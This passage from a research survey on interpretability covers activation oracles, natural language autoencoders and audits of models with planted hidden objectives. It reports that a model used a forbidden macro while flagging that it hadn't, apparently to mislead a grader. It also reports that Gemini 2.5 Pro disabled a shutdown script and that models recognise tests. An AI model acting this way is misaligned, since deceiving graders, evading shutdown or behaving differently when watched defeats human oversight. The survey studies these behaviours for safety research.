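The versions still differed greatly in how easily four internal tools could detect the quirk. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, and it often produced the models whose quirks were hardest to detect, though quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. Few other patterns held across quirks, tools and types of model.

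An objective that arises by accident would probably also be mixed into ordinary training, so success at finding planted objectives probably overstates how well an audit would find accidental ones. But these models are small and their quirks are simple, and nobody has a collection of accidental hidden objectives to compare them with.

### Turning activations into sentences

An autoencoder gives an auditor a list of features to interpret, while other tools produce sentences. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation from the target model into a copy of the model while the copy reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The copy's continuation is read as a description of the activation. LatentQA also trains the copy to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

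Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activation Oracles*, extend LatentQA to about a million varied examples. The oracle learns to answer questions about a system prompt, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after the point where an activation came from. Its input contains a placeholder token for each activation $v$ under study. Early in the network, the researchers add $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that token:

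$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, whichever layer it came from. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool, although it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

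A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions with known answers. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared error and report the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

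where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. To keep the descriptions readable, they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text.

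Agents auditing Marks and colleagues' model with an NLA could find its hidden objective without any training data. They typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

### Fluent descriptions that the activations don't support

A description can be false even if the reconstructor can use it to recover the activation accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. If a verbalizer always wrote "Sweden" for texts about Norway, the reconstructor could learn this substitution and score perfectly, while a human reader would be misled.

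*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose initial training used implausible statements. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Normal NLAs also invent a lot. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into single claims, and had a model judge check each claim against the text that the activation came from. The text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions still conveyed the gist of the text, since a judge that saw only the descriptions picked the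 true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the activation, because the activation may hold information that the model added. This defence is more plausible for a claim about the model's plans than for three wrong names.

More training may not solve the problem. Confabulation stayed roughly level in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs, and it rose as reconstruction improved in the three open models that Lek and colleagues trained. Lek and colleagues also point out that the score ignores some true information. For activations of length one, the lowest possible expected error given a description $z$ is

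$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it. Lek and colleagues' alternative has the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred activation with the description's help, and then ruling out north and south is useful. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation.

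For now, auditors rely on rules of thumb. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only answers that appeared at least eight times. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left four out of five cases without an answer.

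### Reading or guessing

Even a correct description may not come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier evaluations of these tools, such as naming a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA model averaged 64%, the same as the ordinary model when it just read the text.

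They then trained a target model on facts about invented people. LatentQA and Patchscopes, using verbalizers that hadn't been trained on these facts, got none of them right. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer was trained on the facts, so a faithful reading of the target's activations should have scored zero. The verbalizers scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the question and method, apparently by drawing on their own training. Karvonen and colleagues' more broadly trained oracles did recover some facts of this kind, so the first failure doesn't apply to every verbalizer.

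In the NLA audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already encoded the fake Oxford paper. Its descriptions might come from those weights rather than from the activations. An auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective may not mind, since either source is equally useful for that. There is some evidence that the activations mattered, because NLAs for a later layer presumably started from the same weights but their descriptions never mentioned reward models.

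Using an NLA trained for the original model would avoid giving the verbalizer the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. Training on the suspect model can even be harmful. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that could no longer name the concept they had trained on, although an oracle for the base model could. The fine-tuned oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

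Oracles can also succeed by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) controlled for this with phrases such as "That means we only need to", which a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one with information missing, so that the activations differed even though the tokens were identical. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. It did better when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change while the text was still almost the same and a language model reading the text did not detect it.

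Some apparent failures come from the scoring. On a test for flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle's free-text answers were right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". Scoring the same answers as a two-way choice, by the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a more practical test in *Would this change your answer?* They collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A separate agent then had to predict, from the original transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder didn't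 improve its predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent in this study could read the causes in the prompt, whereas a planted secret is deliberately left out of it. The study also excluded activation patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene could have run the experiment itself.

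### Does the model represent its situation as a test?

Developers have started to use such readouts before releasing a model, and to report the findings in system cards, which describe a model's testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give several examples from Anthropic's 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The most convincing example led to evidence outside the network. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This suggested a problem with the training data, where the researchers found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

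A case from Mythos Preview is more worrying but has less support. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. The researchers tested the general idea with an intervention on Opus 4.6, in a toy task where the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The effect suggests that the represented reward influenced the choice, but the behaviour was fragile and didn't replicate on Anthropic's public service. The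 experiment also doesn't establish what Mythos Preview was doing with its macro.

The largest investigation concerned evaluation awareness, where a model represents its situation as a test. Good behaviour during a test is less reassuring if the model might act differently elsewhere. For each Opus 4.6 transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the responses and counted the model as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. The model was counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never wrote that it might be in a test.

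They compared this with 50 ordinary coding sessions. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as a rough noise level, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be as high as 14%, so an evaluation with a flag rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. Steering towards a representation of being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when someone adds it, but it might do so even if the unsteered model had never represented the concept. Rewriting the prompts is a better test because it doesn't edit the activations directly. When Claude made the prompts more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a request from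 a chemist, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

In the blackmail scenario with Kyle, the NLA also detected test awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. The NLA's output didn't mention a test even for tokens next to such statements. The absence of a detection is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The experiments also don't show whether Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse if it had represented the situations as real.

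Researchers can plant evaluation awareness too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model with planted awareness believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers ask with the two options in both orders, to cancel out a preference for the last one, and compare the logits of the two answers. This is easier to score than a free description, but it can only detect beliefs that researchers think to ask about.

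## Do results on closed tasks overstate progress on aligning agents?

Asking an oracle to choose between evaluation and deployment closes an open question, and many of the most convincing results in mechanistic interpretability come from closed questions. Some critics think that this makes the field look more useful than it is for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

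1. The best-supported explanations of neural networks concern closed tasks.
2. Researchers chose those tasks because their tools work there.
3. Alignment is about open-ended behaviour, especially that of agents.
4. The field's successes therefore say little about whether it can help to align agents.

The best-supported explanations concern closed tasks. Nobody has explained a web agent's choice of action in nearly as much detail as the workings of the network that adds modulo 113. But researchers still disagree about how adding networks combine their two inputs, and the two-name circuit fails its completeness test. So there may be less success on closed tasks to overstate than critics suppose.

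Choosing tasks for convenience distorts the published success rate. Suppose a tool works on 90% of closed tasks and 10% of open-ended ones, and researchers publish nine closed studies for every open-ended one. The tool will succeed in 82% of published studies, but someone using it on an agent, whose outputs are open-ended, should expect it to work 10% of the time.

Researchers also have a good reason to start with simple tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Testing is easiest where a wrong proposal would be exposed, usually on a task with known answers. A method that can't find a known mechanism in a small network probably can't be trusted on an agent, but finding the mechanism doesn't guarantee that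 the method will work on the agent.

Alignment is only partly about open-ended behaviour. An agent can write anything, but whether it disabled a shutdown script is a yes-or-no question. Knowing which questions to ask is harder. In the audits of models with planted secrets, thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than testing it.

Closed tasks can still teach us something about agents, so the conclusion is reasonable if it means only that a good explanation of a closed task is weak evidence that anyone could explain an agent equally well.

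### How many findings have changed practice

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who work in interpretability themselves, argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that too few of the field's findings have led anyone to build or use models differently. One reason they give is that many mechanistic studies of language models look only at the next token, while real use involves many tokens. They also cite a citation analysis that found that other researchers mostly borrow interpretability's concepts and seldom credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

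At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on practical use. The share flagged would probably be higher in the field as a whole.

Stephen Casper, who has criticised the field's reliance on toy tasks, argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in 2025 and called the search for mechanistic explanations misguided, because a large model may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person could follow. If they are right, better tests won't help, because no such explanation exists.

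Orgad and colleagues also give counterexamples. The most relevant is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase. Researchers can study it on prompts where the correct next token is known, yet it influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that produces open-ended text. Findings from closed tasks can therefore matter well outside them, but this example doesn't show that they help with alignment, because Mamba is an advance in capability.

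A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, lists more than 200 papers on applying mechanistic interpretability and sorts the applications into alignment, capability and efficiency. This is evidence that some researchers do try to use the findings. But the number of papers doesn't show whether simpler methods would have worked as well. On AxBench, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

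### The case for urgency

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people need to see inside models because behaviour alone is a poor guide to deception. He compares testing a model by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that would find a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

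Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also warns that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready.

Much of the evidence for this optimism comes from closed questions. For example, the essay describes a circuit that a model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Amodei also reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

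The strongest evidence in Amodei's essay is an auditing exercise with a planted problem, in which some teams used interpretability tools productively. Later audits with AI agents had more mixed results. Amodei acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value. His argument from urgency is a reason to work on closing that gap, but it isn't evidence that anyone can close it in time.

### How much an explanation has to cover

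Some researchers think that only near-complete reverse engineering would be enough. Sharkey and colleagues argue that it is necessary because models may solve problems in ways that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their skin instead of their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who searches a network only for familiar concepts could miss such strategies. Sharkey and colleagues accept that the field is still far from most of its goals.

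How complete is complete enough? In a dialogue called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, sceptics and a defender discuss a common measure. The researcher replaces part or all of a model with an explanation of it and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

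Here $L$ is the average prediction error, and the baseline is a crude method, such as guessing from word frequencies. Suppose the baseline's error is 7.0, a new model's is 2.0 and an older model's is 2.1. An explanation that predicts text only as well as the older model would score 4.9/5.0, or 98%, even though it might leave out everything that makes the new model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous.

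One sceptic estimates that this is roughly the situation with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and so wants about 99% of a large model's performance explained. Current results are far below that. The defender's best example is an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words already in the text. Researchers accounted for 77% of its effect on ordinary text, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation.

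That head is one of the two negative name movers from the two-name circuit. Its role there was puzzling, but later work found that it has a more general role in ordinary text. Studying a closed task can therefore lead to a broader finding, although this one covers a single head and not a whole model's behaviour.

The defender replies that GPT-4 is probably much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, a partial explanation could be valuable as long as it covers those places. But the average score can't show whether it does, because an explanation could score 98% and miss all of them. The defender also accepts that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require something like 99.9%.

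### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task better than simpler tools. The task was detecting users who want help with something harmful. They expected an autoencoder to help because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

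The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations, was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

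The autoencoders also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, it scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than with the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data. On familiar kinds of prompt, the drop was less than 0.003, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the problem.

The team could not tell why the autoencoders did worse. The autoencoders may have failed to learn the right features, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They did help the team discover, through a feature for question marks, that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this clue before training the final probes. The linear probe benefited too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

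Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also studied probes, with similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at finding accidental patterns in data. The DeepMind team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but keep the tool for exploring unexpected behaviour.

The researchers could tell that the autoencoders did worse than the linear probe because the task was closed, with every prompt either harmful or not. They could not have learned this from how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knows how much accuracy is enough. But the linear probe's success doesn't explain how Gemma represents harm, and classifying a user's request is much easier than explaining what an agent does with it.

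### Proxy tasks

In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made this kind of test central to its work. Orgad and colleagues describe the team's approach as "pragmatic", because it aims to solve specific problems instead of only reverse-engineering models. The team picks a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

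One of the team's main examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The team considers this a success for work on model internals. It acknowledges that such a vector might itself contain something that causes misbehaviour, but doubts that this happened here.

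In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was acting as an agent, solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and was warned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Editing the prompt gave them a convincing explanation of the agent's behaviour, but not a mechanistic one, because they had not examined the model's internals.

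In both examples, the researchers measured open-ended behaviour by counting misaligned responses or disabled scripts, and ignored most of what the model wrote. This made the tasks closed. A proxy task therefore has the same weakness as other closed tasks, because a method can do well on it and still fail at the real goal. The team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends asking, before starting, whether success on the task would change anyone's mind about the larger goal, and replacing the task if the answer later becomes no.

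Other researchers had different objections to the approach. One argued that people who make major discoveries, such as Newton and Darwin, can rarely say in advance how their work will be useful. On this view, choosing projects by whether they will prove useful within ten years steers people away from the deep understanding that alignment may require. The same critic worried that much of the field now aims for small reductions in risk and no longer tries to solve the problem.

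Defenders of the approach replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that risk can be greatly reduced without a complete theory of intelligence. Another commenter questioned whether curiosity is a safe guide, since it also drove much of the AI progress that created the risk. The DeepMind team does want some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, so the disagreement is mostly about how many should. That depends on whether alignment needs a breakthrough, which can't be determined from results on any proxy task.

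*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* defends a similar division of labour. It treats interpretability as one useful safeguard among several and argues that critics of behavioural testing often hold it to a stricter standard than they apply to interpretability, though neither method is highly reliable alone.

### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Barez and colleagues build their survey around this question and leave it open. They write that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption they call "largely untested". To test it, researchers would have to show that an explanation helps with a safety task, such as detecting deception, and that other methods can't do the task equally well.

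The survey still predicts that mechanistic analysis will remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. In one of its examples, researchers trained models to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared. Ordinary tests missed the behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. This supports looking inside models, but detecting a planted behaviour doesn't require an explanation of how it works. "Indispensable" therefore seems stronger than the evidence supports, especially if the main question is untested.

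Barez and colleagues are more cautious about using an explanation to declare a model safe. If a search of 30% of a model's computation finds no circuit for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%. They recommend reporting how much of the model a search covered, and combining mechanistic evidence with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

They also point out that even a good explanation leaves part of the alignment problem unsolved. Knowing which components make a model refuse a request can help someone change which requests it refuses, but someone still has to decide which ones it should refuse.
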